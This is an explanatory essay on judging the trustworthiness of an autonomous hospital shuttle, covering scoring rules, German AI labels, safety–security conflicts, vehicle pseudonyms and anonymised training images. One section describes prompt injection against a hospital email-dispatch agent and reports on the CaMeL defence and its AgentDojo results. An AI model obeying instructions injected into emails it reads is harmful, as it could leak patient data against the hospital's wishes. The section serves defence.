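None of these rules distinguishes a grade based on thousands of tests from one based on three. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, makes the difference visible. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is the support for the claim, disbelief is the support against it, and uncertainty is the share that the evidence leaves open. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations, a common choice is

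belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability that somebody would assign to the claim before seeing any evidence. The expected probability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

Suppose testers attack the shuttle's radio link 38 times and get through 7 times, but attack the rival's link only 3 times, without success. Suppose also that the shuttle stops within the target distance in all 18 trials, and the rival in 17 of 18. With a base rate of 0.5 for each claim, the opinions are as follows.

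| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle resists an attack | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| Rival resists an attack | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| Shuttle stops in time | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.95 |
| Rival stops in time | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Shuttle does both | 0.738 | 0.175 | 0.087 | 0.76 |
| Rival does both | 0.643 | 0.050 | 0.307 | 0.72 |

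Both vehicles have the same expected probability of resisting an attack, but the shuttle's maker should repair the link, while the rival's maker should commission more tests. The last two rows combine the claims, assuming they are independent. The joint claim fails if either part fails, so the disbeliefs d₁ and d₂ combine to d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂. The rule then divides the remainder between belief and uncertainty so that the joint claim's expected probability is the product of the two claims' expected probabilities.

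The independence assumption is doubtful here, because a hacker who breaks in might also block the brakes. The base rate is another weak point. An assessor who distrusts new radio links might choose 0.2 instead of 0.5, which would lower the rival's expected probability of resisting an attack from 0.80 to 0.68 but the shuttle's only from 0.80 to 0.785. The base rate therefore matters most where the evidence is thinnest, though readers can at least see this from the uncertainty figure.

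### A class or a profile

The four rules do not agree on the better vehicle.

| Rule | Shuttle | Rival | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of six attributes (low is good) | 1.17 | 1.33 | Shuttle |
| Weakest attribute | D | C | Rival |
| Choquet integral, safety and security | 0.70 | 0.73 | Rival |
| Subjective logic, expected probability for safety and security | 0.76 | 0.72 | Shuttle |

The average assumes equal steps between the letters, but the letters only establish an order. If a D scored 5 instead of 3, the shuttle's total would rise from 7 to 9, and the rival would win with 8. Both scorings respect the order of the letters. The Choquet calculation has the same weakness, since it turned a D into 0.5 by assuming equal steps. For this conversion, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, a method in which people judge how much more attractive one level is than another. These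 judgments give the steps a meaning, but it depends on whom the analysts ask.

Weights are value judgements too. A patient who doesn't want her employer to know about her treatment will give privacy more weight than a commuter does. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, because it implies that one step of privacy is worth exactly one step of safety.

A single class can also hide a conflict between properties. Suppose the operator keeps the recorder's images for longer to help accident investigators. Comprehensibility rises from B to A, and privacy falls from C to D. The total score remains 7, so the class stays the same even though people on the pavement have lost some privacy.

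A profile shows this change and requires no weights. Buyers can still rank two vehicles if one is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) calls this relation dominance and uses it to decide which of several vehicles at a junction should be believed about a pedestrian. In its example, one vehicle dominates the others because it is closest and has the best viewing angle. Two of the others are incomparable, because one is closer and the other has the better angle. The shuttle and its rival are also incomparable, as most pairs will be. If grades were unrelated and never tied, one vehicle would dominate the other on six attributes in only 1 of 32 pairs.

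Buyers therefore have a strong case for one label. A hospital with ten bids would have 60 grades to compare, and its purchasing manager would probably combine them in her head, using weights that nobody else could check. A public rule at least lets losing bidders see why they lost. People also understand a single letter quickly, as the EU's energy labels for refrigerators show. But an energy label grades only a refrigerator's electricity use relative to its size and type, whereas the qualities that make up trustworthiness have no common unit. The EU's tyre label is a better model, because it grades fuel efficiency, wet grip and noise separately on one sticker.

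A shuttle's label could likewise show six letter grades, each beside the grade required, and state the route and conditions they apply to. A buyer in a hurry only has to check whether any grade is below the requirement. If the authority requires a C for security, the shuttle fails and the rival passes. This method doesn't decide between two vehicles that both pass, but the buyer can then apply her own priorities.

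### A verdict with reasons

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS that reaches one verdict on an AI application of any kind without calculating a class. Assessors first rate how much protection the application needs in each of six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They can set aside any dimension with a low need except reliability, where a low need would mean that random outputs would do just as well. In the remaining dimensions, they judge whether the risks left after all measures are negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

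If the risks are unacceptable in any of these dimensions, assessors must not call the application trustworthy. If they are negligible in all of them, the application is trustworthy. In all other cases, the maker has to show that the remaining risks are practically unavoidable because reducing them would increase risks elsewhere, and has to justify the priority it chose. Without a plausible justification, the application is not considered trustworthy.

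This procedure separates two weaknesses that an average would treat alike. The shuttle's C for privacy comes partly from the images that investigators need, so its maker may be able to justify that grade. The D for security comes from a shared password, which serves no other goal, so the shuttle fails until the operator creates separate accounts. The verdict depends heavily on what the assessor considers unavoidable, and two assessors may differ. But because they have to give reasons, a third person can examine their disagreement, which is hardly possible when the dispute is over a set of 62 weights.

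### German labels in 2026

Germany has tried to turn such schemes into a label buyers can recognise. In November 2023 the initiative MISSION KI announced a seal of approval for AI (VDE, *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence*, 2023). According to Fraunhofer IAIS (2023), one of the partners, the voluntary seal could set minimum requirements for applications on which the AI Act imposes little more than a transparency duty.

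Two years later the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal for low-risk AI. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the procedure produces a test report. Start-ups can use it in tenders, and public buyers can compare products by uniform criteria.

The standard combines ideas from VDE SPEC 90012 and the Fraunhofer catalogue. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, a company first determines how much protection its application needs, then grades observables in six dimensions from A to D and combines the grades for each criterion. A criterion with a high protection need requires an A. The result is a pass or a fail, so the standard sets the minimum grades that VDE SPEC 90012 lacks. A D is the worst of four grades here but the middle of seven in VDE SPEC 90012, which can mislead readers who know both schemes.

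Companies may assess themselves, and an external check is optional. A result applies only to the assessed version and lapses if the purpose changes or the developers modify the system significantly. The OECD also notes that the standard does not quantify the remaining risk.

The funded project ended in December 2025, but VDE continued to promote its results. In February 2026, VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offered companies help with evaluating their products and recommended the standard. VDE also still presents VDE SPEC 90012 as a building block for demonstrating trust in AI. AIQ, a company founded by the state of Hesse and VDE, offers a separate testing framework for all kinds of AI models.

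These offers are of limited use for the shuttle. The MISSION KI standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so the maker could apply it to the display that predicts arrival times, but it is unsuitable for the network that detects pedestrians.

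## Conflicts of security with safety and function

The shuttle in the last comparison had an A for safety and a D for security. To raise the security grade, its maker will add locks, checks and updates, and some of them will make the vehicle less safe or less punctual. Putzer and Wozniak mention that safety and security may support or exclude each other. Buchheit (2018), in *Trustworthiness in Industrial System Design*, concludes that engineers cannot build such attributes one at a time. One of his examples is a carbon dioxide fire suppression system, which protects the equipment but endangers anyone in the room.

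### Four relations

Specialists distinguish four relations between safety and security. An early paper, *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009), described a range from reinforcement to strong antagonism. Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou then named the four relations. Both also worked on the survey that later authors usually cite, *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015).

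| Relation | Meaning | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | The system can meet one requirement only if it meets the other | The emergency brake is safe only if nobody can forge the readings of its distance sensor |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A mechanical limiter at 20 km/h reduces the harm from a software error and from a hijacker |
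| Antagonism | Requirements or measures conflict | In a power failure, the door should let passengers out and keep strangers from getting in |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Padded handrails and the password for the maintenance website |

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, make the relations more precise by looking at unwanted events. Their definition of antagonism for networks of probabilities fits the shuttle's door well. Let L mean that the door is locked, T that a passenger is trapped in a fire, and S that a stranger gets in. The two events are antagonistic if

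P(T | L) > P(T | not L) and P(S | not L) > P(S | L).

Locking the door makes one event more likely and the other less likely, so no setting of the lock is best for both.

The same two measures can relate differently in different designs. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) found in its case study that the same events could interact in very different ways. If the shuttle checks every sensor message for tampering, the check also catches messages garbled by electrical noise, which is reinforcement, but a slow check delays the brakes, which is antagonism.

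### Locked or unlocked on failure

When the power fails, the shuttle's door has to be either locked or unlocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire accompanies one power failure in 2,000 and a malicious stranger tries the door in one in 50. Unlocking is then the better choice if trapping a passenger in a fire is more than 40 times as bad as letting the stranger in. Since a fire can kill several people and most intruders would be thieves, the passenger door should unlock. Most of the conflict goes away if the driving computer is in a cabinet with its own door, which should stay locked because nobody needs to escape from it.

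An airliner's cockpit door is hard to design because it must keep intruders out but let the crew in during an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced doors. According to the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, the door of an Airbus A320 operated by Germanwings locked whenever it closed. A crew member outside could type an emergency code, for instance if the pilots seemed to be unconscious. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody reacted, the door unlocked for five seconds. It also unlocked if its power supply failed. But a pilot who moved a switch to LOCK overrode the code and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so repeatedly. The override is useful if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

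On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, now alone, deliberately set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. He did not respond to the buzzer, to four calls on the intercom or to blows on the door. All 150 people on board died when the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps.

BEA attributed the crash to the co-pilot's decision and to a medical certification system that relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. It also found that the door had prevented anyone from entering the cockpit in time, and said that a door cannot address a risk that may be present on both sides of it. The rules covered unconscious pilots, but they were written on the assumption that attackers would come from outside, and nobody had fully considered a threat from inside.

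BEA nevertheless recommended no change to the door. It considered letting pilots open it from outside by fingerprint or with a key, and moving it back so that the lavatory would be on the pilots' side. It concluded that each change would weaken security or add costs with little or no benefit to security, and that attacks from the cabin were a greater threat than another crash like this one. BEA stated its priority openly but did not quantify the two risks, so a reader can't check how close the decision was.

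Airlines instead tried keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, which EASA recommended shortly after the crash so that a flight attendant could open the door to a returning pilot. BEA saw the benefit but warned that letting an additional person into the cockpit is itself a security risk. In 2016 EASA left the decision to the airlines, and German airlines then dropped the rule. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* reports that they argued it gave more people access to the cockpit and meant opening the door more often.

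In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville had a seizure moments after the captain left the cockpit, according to *Single Pilot Operations?*, a summary by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI). The captain returned after eight minutes but could not get in with the standard procedure and had to use the emergency code, according to Fox News' *Lufthansa flight flew 10 minutes without conscious pilot investigation reveals*.

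EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the recommendation in May 2026. EASA now says the rule has shown no new risks that outweigh the danger of a locked-out pilot, either in countries where it is mandatory, such as the United States and China, or at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. The recommendation is not binding, and an airline can use another method if it documents an equivalent level of safety. EASA also stresses that incapacity and deliberate acts remain very rare. Because there are so few events, experience can show that the rule causes little trouble but can hardly show how many accidents it prevents.

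The shuttle's designers must also consider whether the people they trust could cause harm. An operator who can lock all the doors remotely can protect passengers from an attacker outside, but could also lock them in through malice or carelessness. An inside handle that always opens the door when the shuttle is stationary removes this danger, but it also lets an attacker inside open the door to another.

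### Authentication and braking distance

A vehicle can block forged commands by authenticating its messages. The sender uses a secret key, shared with the receiver, to calculate a short tag from each message and attaches the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. These calculations take time, and Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues point out in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* that delays from cryptography can conflict with limits on worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take to finish.

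Even without this delay, the shuttle cannot quite stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. The next table shows how much faster it hits him if authentication delays the brakes. The delays are invented, but they range from the time for a quick check by a dedicated security chip to the time needed to set up a remote connection again.

| Added delay | Extra distance | Speed at impact, pedestrian 12 m ahead |
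|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.3 km/h |
| 1 millisecond | 0.6 cm | 5.4 km/h |
| 10 milliseconds | 6 cm | 5.7 km/h |
| 100 milliseconds | 56 cm | 8.5 km/h |
| 300 milliseconds | 1.7 m | 12.6 km/h |

The shuttle should authenticate the messages between its camera computer and its brakes, because the security benefit is large and a delay of a millisecond is negligible. However, the worst-case delay matters more than the average. If one check takes 2 milliseconds and 50 messages are waiting, the last one is delayed by 100 milliseconds. Messages to the brakes should therefore have their own queue.

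Designers can also let the brakes respond before the check is complete. If the tag turns out to be wrong after 100 milliseconds, the shuttle releases the brakes, having slowed by about 1 km/h. A forged message could then cause a slight jerk but no emergency stop. This would be a bad idea for a command to accelerate, because obeying a false one would do much more harm.

Checks on people take much longer than checks on messages. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, warn that authentication can compromise a safety-critical function by delaying access to it. In the 15 seconds that a crew member has to wait at the cockpit door, the shuttle would travel 83 metres. If the shuttle's remote operator had to spend ten seconds entering a code from a hardware token before each stop command, the shuttle would travel 56 metres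 in that time. It is better to have operators log in with the token at the start of a shift and let the stop button work without another login. But then anyone who sits down at an unattended desk can stop the shuttle, so the control room needs a lock.

### Urgent patches and renewed approval

When somebody publishes a vulnerability in the shuttle's radio software, the manufacturer should fix it within days. But any change to the software may introduce a fault, and an authority approved the shuttle with the old version. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to respond to vulnerabilities within a reasonable time. UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, requires them to assess whether an update affects the approved systems and, if it does, to go back to the approval authority. Neither regulation specifies how many days are reasonable.

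Delayed and hasty software updates have both caused serious harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. By Microsoft's estimate, it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.

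Suppose a security patch changes the shuttle's driving computer, and the authority wants a new run of 2,995 failure-free encounters, the number that supports a limit of one miss in a thousand. At two encounters an hour each, ten test shuttles running ten hours a day need 15 days. During this time the weakness is public and the fleet is exposed to attack. If the maker sends out the patch immediately, every shuttle may carry the same new braking fault.

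A better design avoids most of this conflict by running the radio software on a separate computer, a gateway, that can pass only a few fixed commands to the driving computer. Most urgent patches will concern the gateway, because outsiders can reach it. After each patch, the maker has to show that the gateway still delivers a stop command in time. An automatic test can check this every five seconds, so 2,995 trials take a little over four hours. The argument holds only if the gateway is separate, which the authority has to check beforehand.

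The operator can also switch off the radio link until the patch is ready. This protects the shuttle but reduces its function. If it gets stuck behind a parked vehicle three times a day and a technician needs 20 minutes to reach it each time, passengers lose an hour of service a day. If the wait for the patch is short, switching off the link is probably the right choice, as long as the shuttle can reach a safe stop without it.

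### The remote-stop channel

The shuttle's remote operator can press a button to stop the vehicle. The button is too slow to replace the automatic emergency brake, but it helps with dangers that develop over several seconds or minutes, such as smoke in the cabin or a flooded underpass ahead. However, the channel that carries the command also connects the brakes to a public mobile network, so an attacker may be able to stop the shuttle remotely too.

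STPA-Sec is a method for analysing such a channel. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control and not only from broken components. Sun and colleagues describe how STPA-Sec derives security requirements from unsafe or insecure control actions. An analysis of the remote stop could go as follows.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent. Here these are an injury to a passenger or a passer-by, and a blocked road to the hospital.
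2. They draw the control structure. The operator's console sends commands through the mobile network to the gateway, which passes them to the driving computer and the brakes. Video, speed and position travel back to the operator.
3. They ask how the command to stop could lead to a loss, as the table below shows.
4. They look for causes of each case, both accidental and deliberate.
5. They turn the results into constraints that the design has to meet.

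| Problem with the stop command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not arrive | No signal in the underpass | Somebody jams the signal | The shuttle drives into deep water |
| Arrives when it should not | The operator selects the wrong shuttle | Somebody forges the command | A standing passenger falls |
| Arrives too late | The network is overloaded | Somebody floods the network | The shuttle passes the last safe place to stop |
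| Ends too soon | The console restarts and clears the command | Somebody forges a release | The shuttle moves off while a passenger is getting out |

The first row suggests that the shuttle must stop by itself after a set time without contact with the console. The second and fourth suggest that it must accept commands only from a logged-in operator and that the gateway should close the connection after several failed login attempts. Each constraint is reasonable on its own, but together they let anyone with a suitable transmitter stop the shuttle without knowing a password, because a few failed attempts close the connection and the loss of contact then stops the vehicle. A safety team that wrote only the first constraint and a security team that wrote only the other two might both miss this.

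The analysts can partly repair the design by making the gateway ignore a sender who fails to log in, while keeping the connection to the real operator open. Somebody can still jam the signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that contact breaks off for more than two seconds five times a day, and for more than ten seconds once a week. If the shuttle stops after two seconds without contact, it makes 35 unnecessary stops a week. If it stops after ten seconds, it makes one, but it can travel 56 metres while nobody can stop it remotely. The automatic brake still works during that time, so the longer limit is the better choice on most of the route. Before the underpass, the shuttle could wait until it has contact.

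The table also shows that stopping and releasing need different protection. A false stop command on the shuttle usually causes delay, but a false release could crush someone in the door. It therefore makes sense to accept a stop from any operator on duty but require a second confirmation for a release. A stop should also be gentle unless there is an obstacle ahead, so that a forged command is less likely to make passengers fall.

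### Joint or separate analysis

Many companies still analyse safety and security separately. Grechi and colleagues explain that in the car industry the two teams often have little contact and follow different standards, ISO 26262 for safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, each with its own terms and documents. They propose a joint model in which an attack can be one of the causes in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures behind it.

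The evidence for joint methods is weaker than the argument for them. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 model-based methods for analysing safety and security together and found that most merge existing fault trees with attack trees, which model attacks the way fault trees model failures. None added a new element for modelling the interaction between safety and security, or a new measure of the dependencies. Some methods cannot represent a conflict like that of the locked door without an extension, because their diagrams cannot show that an event does *not* happen. Where a method treats attacks and failures as the same kind of event, existing tools can still calculate the risk, but analysts can no longer study the trade-offs between safety and security.

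Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for industrial systems. Many authors call for conflicts to be resolved, but only a few methods try to find and resolve them, and several others only claim to help. One method, based on Bayesian networks, needs probabilities that are hard to obtain. Another generates attack and failure scenarios automatically but cannot discover risks that nobody has seen before. STPA-SafeSec, a relative of STPA-Sec, can reveal conflicts, but Kolb and colleagues note that people who know the field have to do the work by hand.

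*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* describes a method that ranks the risks to an industrial system from both accidents and attacks. It shows on a simple case how this can help to decide between conflicting requirements, then analyses a pipeline and its control system. These applications are encouraging, but they do not show that two separate teams would have missed the conflict. A fair test would give the same design to joint and separate teams and compare the conflicts each group found and the hours it needed. The two surveys instead compare what the methods can express and calculate.

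Until such tests exist, the case for joint analysis rests on examples like the closed connection above. A limited joint analysis would be enough to find that conflict. The two teams could work separately, exchange their lists of constraints, and then meet to check, for each pair, whether either constraint could defeat the other. With 20 constraints on each list, they would have 400 pairs to check, which would take perhaps two days.

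### What a defence costs a software agent

Software agents have the same conflict between security and function. Suppose the hospital's dispatch program uses a language model to read emails from the wards and assign porters to jobs. A message from outside may contain instructions that the hospital never authorised, and the model can treat them as part of its task. Reading no messages would prevent this, but then the program could not do its job.

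In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a less drastic defence, CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while the other reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. The software around them records where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a security policy. For example, it can stop the agent from sending a patient list to an address that appeared only in an incoming email.

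On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks such as handling emails and bank payments, an undefended agent completed 84 per cent of the tasks. With CaMeL it completed 77 per cent, and the design guaranteed that the policies held. If this 7-point drop carried over to 1,000 dispatch jobs a day, staff would have to handle about 70 more of them.

The figure may not carry over, because the loss of function depends on the task. A defence that fixes the plan before reading any messages has little effect on "send a porter to every ward on this list". It interferes much more with "do whatever the ward's email asks", because the plan then depends on the untrusted text. The guarantee is also only as good as the policies, which somebody at the hospital has to write. If they are too strict, the program will keep asking for approval, and busy staff may start approving everything unread.

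## Conflicts between privacy and safety

The remote operator who can stop the shuttle has to see what is in front of it, so the vehicle sends her pictures of the street. Some show patients on their way to the oncology department. The shuttle also records images for accident investigators, and its maker wants to use old images to train a better pedestrian detector. Suppose it also exchanges positions with nearby cars by radio. Using more data usually improves safety but reduces privacy. Good engineering removes much more of this conflict in some of these activities than in others.

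### Seeing people without keeping them

Shuttles film pedestrians, and according to JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief from the European Commission's research centre, getting consent from people outside the vehicle is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. According to the brief, developers can avoid the problem by processing the data in real time or by properly removing anything that identifies people.

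Real-time processing suits the pedestrian detector well. The detector has half a second, or ten images, to recognise a pedestrian, and the computer can then overwrite the images. Overwriting them does not impair detection, so this conflict almost disappears.

The operator's video is harder to deal with because it leaves the vehicle. The shuttle could send video only when it asks for help. If it made three calls of three minutes each in ten hours of driving (invented figures), it would send nine minutes of video. But for the rest of the day the operator would not notice a passenger who had collapsed, and a smoke detector in the cabin would cover only part of what she watches for. Blurring faces before transmission reduces safety less. She rarely needs to recognise anybody, though she can no longer tell from a pedestrian's eyes whether he has noticed the shuttle.

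### Pseudonyms and silent periods

Cameras cannot see round corners, so vehicles can broadcast their position, speed and heading up to ten times a second to let others calculate whether their paths will cross. Anyone with a receiver can pick up these broadcasts. Petit, Broekhuis and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicles*, call it a misconception that tracking cars this way takes a global attacker with extensive resources. A route that begins at the same house and ends at the same office every day can identify a driver even without a name.

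Vehicles sign these messages so that others can trust them, but a permanent signature would work like a number plate that anyone could read by radio. Each vehicle therefore carries a stock of pseudonyms, which are short-lived certificates without a name, and switches between them. However, if a car at 50 km/h changes its pseudonym between two messages sent a tenth of a second apart, the new pseudonym appears only 1.4 metres further along the same lane. Emara (2017) explains in *Safety-aware Location Privacy in VANET* that tracking software can link such messages, so changing pseudonyms while an eavesdropper is receiving them does not prevent tracking.

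The usual remedy is a silent period, in which the vehicle stops broadcasting for a few seconds and resumes under a new pseudonym, ideally among other vehicles that have done the same. During those seconds, it disappears from the collision warning systems of everyone around it.

Lefèvre, Petit and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Impact of V2X privacy strategies on intersection collision avoidance systems* (2013). They simulated traffic at an intersection and compared how well a warning system that relied on the broadcasts avoided collisions under different rules for changing pseudonyms and different lengths of silence. Under one rule, from the American standard SAE J2735, a vehicle changes its pseudonym every 120 seconds and then stays silent for a random 3 to 13 seconds. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, summarises the result in its *Pre-standardization study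 on pseudonym change management* (2025) as decent privacy but drastically lower safety, because a vehicle could fall silent just as it entered the intersection. Emara reports that Lefèvre and colleagues claim the warning system can work well with silences of less than two seconds.

A rough calculation shows why long silences reduce safety so much. Under the SAE rule, a car is silent for 8 seconds on average after every 120 seconds of broadcasting, or about 6 per cent of the time. When two such cars approach the same corner, there is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one is silent at any given moment. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres during a 3-second silence and 181 metres during a 13-second one.

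Lefèvre and colleagues proposed that a vehicle should keep its pseudonym until it has left the intersection. ETSI's standards include a related lock that prevents a vehicle from changing its pseudonym when a collision looks imminent, for example less than five seconds away. A program that keeps renewing the lock can make the vehicle trackable indefinitely, so ETSI recommends a maximum of 15 minutes. The lock also comes too late if the other car has already gone silent, since nobody can detect that car by radio.

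Changing pseudonyms very often without any silent period is also dangerous, because old identities stay in neighbouring vehicles' maps for a while. In an ETSI example, a vehicle's map shows six neighbours when there are only two. This privacy measure weakens security as well as safety, because a malicious vehicle with a large stock of valid pseudonyms could use several at once to simulate a traffic jam.

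Later designs try to use less silence. Emara compared six schemes on simulated traffic that reproduces Cologne's roads and travel patterns. He measured privacy by how far a tracker's reconstructed routes deviated from the true ones, and safety by how reliably two warning systems could still calculate what they needed. The best scheme on both counts made all vehicles fall silent together, but he considers full synchronisation difficult in practice. He recommends two other schemes as a workable compromise, in which vehicles stay silent only as long as necessary to prevent tracking.

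*Privacy and Safety Improvement of VANET Data via SRPS* describes a scheme in which a silent vehicle keeps listening and resumes broadcasting when it expects an accident. This should remove most of the danger, because one of the two cars at the corner is usually still broadcasting, but if both are silent, neither hears the other. With the SAE figures, and if the silences are independent, the danger would remain in one encounter out of 256 instead of one out of eight.

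All these results come from simulations. The European research project PRESERVE developed vehicle software that changed pseudonyms but did not use silent periods or check the surroundings. ETSI postponed its comparison of the strategies to a later edition of its study. There is therefore little basis for predicting how many collisions a given rule would cause on real roads.

The shuttle can avoid its own part of the conflict because its whereabouts are not private. It follows a public timetable and route, and its position does not reveal who is on board, so it can broadcast all day under one pseudonym without pausing. The private cars around it do need protection and may stop broadcasting at times, so the shuttle must not treat a corner as empty just because it receives no signal from there. Slowing from 20 to 15 km/h before a blind corner shortens its stopping distance from 12.3 to 8.3 metres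 and adds a few seconds per corner.

Pedestrians could also broadcast their positions through their phones. Huster, Götz and colleagues, in *Privacy Threats in Cooperative Collision Avoidance System Architectures*, warn that such data can reveal social relationships. The conflict is sharper for pedestrians than for cars, because a phone accompanies one person all day, and the people who would benefit most from a collision warning are also the ones whose movements the broadcasts would expose.

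### Training on faces and bodies

The shuttle's detector would overlook fewer people in dark coats if its maker could train it on more pictures of them. The maker could anonymise the pictures first, but how useful they remain for training depends on how much of each person is hidden.

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, altered the training images in two public collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They blurred people's faces, covered them in grey, or replaced them with artificially generated ones, and separately did the same for whole bodies. Then they trained a network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered ones. The scores below are average precision for recognising and outlining people, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a network finds more of the people and makes fewer false detections. Each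 score is the mean of three training runs.

| People in the training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces covered in grey | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Faces replaced | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Bodies covered in grey | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Bodies replaced | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Hiding faces barely affected detection, while blurring bodies made the network useless, probably because a network trained on blurred bodies learns to detect blurs and finds hardly anyone in a sharp picture. Using generated bodies instead recovers part of the loss, but a drop in average precision from 35 to 20 is unlikely to be acceptable in a shuttle, even though average precision does not translate directly into a number of missed pedestrians.

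The result for faces is less reassuring than it looks, because the street scenes contained few detectable faces to hide. The face-detection software found a face for only 25 per cent of the people in Cityscapes and 7 per cent in BDD100K, since most people were far away or not facing the camera. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it found a face for 64 per cent. Blurring these faces lowered the score for finding people from 55.7 to 50.3, and the score for locating points such as elbows and knees from 65.2 to 53.5. With generated faces, the scores were 54.3 and 60.6. A shuttle's cameras would record larger faces when it pulls up beside waiting patients than a car's cameras would in traffic, so the shuttle's results might lie somewhere between those for the street scenes and COCO.

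According to Hukkelås and Lindseth, most earlier studies found that hiding faces does little harm to accuracy on street scenes, though one found that traditional methods could reduce accuracy on Cityscapes. One earlier study also found that bigger networks are less affected, but Hukkelås and Lindseth saw the opposite on COCO and no clear pattern on Cityscapes. They tested only one family of networks, so a shuttle maker would have to repeat the experiment with its own networks.

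The same paper offers two ways to reduce the loss in detection accuracy. When the researchers removed people from the detection targets, anonymising whole bodies did not affect the recognition of cars, buses or trucks, but it worsened the recognition of bicycles and their riders. The maker can therefore hide bodies in images that it uses only to train vehicle detection. Leaving figures with an area below 32 by 32 pixels untouched raised the BDD100K score with generated bodies from 12.8 to 19.9. People that small are probably hard to identify anyway.

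Pedestrian detection remains a trade-off. Hiding faces does not make people anonymous, because clothes, gait and body shape can identify them, and Hukkelås and Lindseth claim no privacy guarantee for any of the methods. A colleague could still recognise a woman with a yellow coat and a crutch who enters the oncology department every Tuesday. The maker can hire volunteers to walk in front of the shuttle in dark coats, but they will not produce all the odd situations of a real street, so it also needs some pictures that show the bodies of real passers-by. It can use only those the detector got wrong, hide the faces, and delete the pictures after training, but until then the people in them remain recognisable.

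### What investigators need

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. It forbids the recorder to store anything that could identify the vehicle or its owner. UN Regulation No. 160, which sets the technical details, also excludes the place, date and time.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive while a person stands by to take over. It requires a second recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as the shuttle, has a similar list that includes requests to and from a remote operator.

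| Investigator's question | Event data recorder | Log under Regulation 157 | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vehicle brake? | Yes | Emergency manoeuvres only | Roughly |
| Who was in control? | No | Yes | No |
| When did it happen? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could the system have seen the pedestrian? | No | No | Yes |
| Who was the pedestrian? | No | No | Often |

The conflict is in the last two rows, because the images that show whether the pedestrian was visible often show who she was. The shuttle could instead store a list of what it detected, such as "adult, 14 metres ahead, walking left". This list contains no faces, and the operator could keep it for months. But it would omit anyone the detector missed, and missed detections are the failures investigators most need to find.

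The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an operator to collect only the personal data its purpose requires and keep them no longer than necessary. Neither of the two recorders needs images, so an operator that wants them usually has to show that its interest in recording outweighs the interests of the people it films. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, expects a more thorough justification the longer an operator stores video, especially beyond 72 hours.

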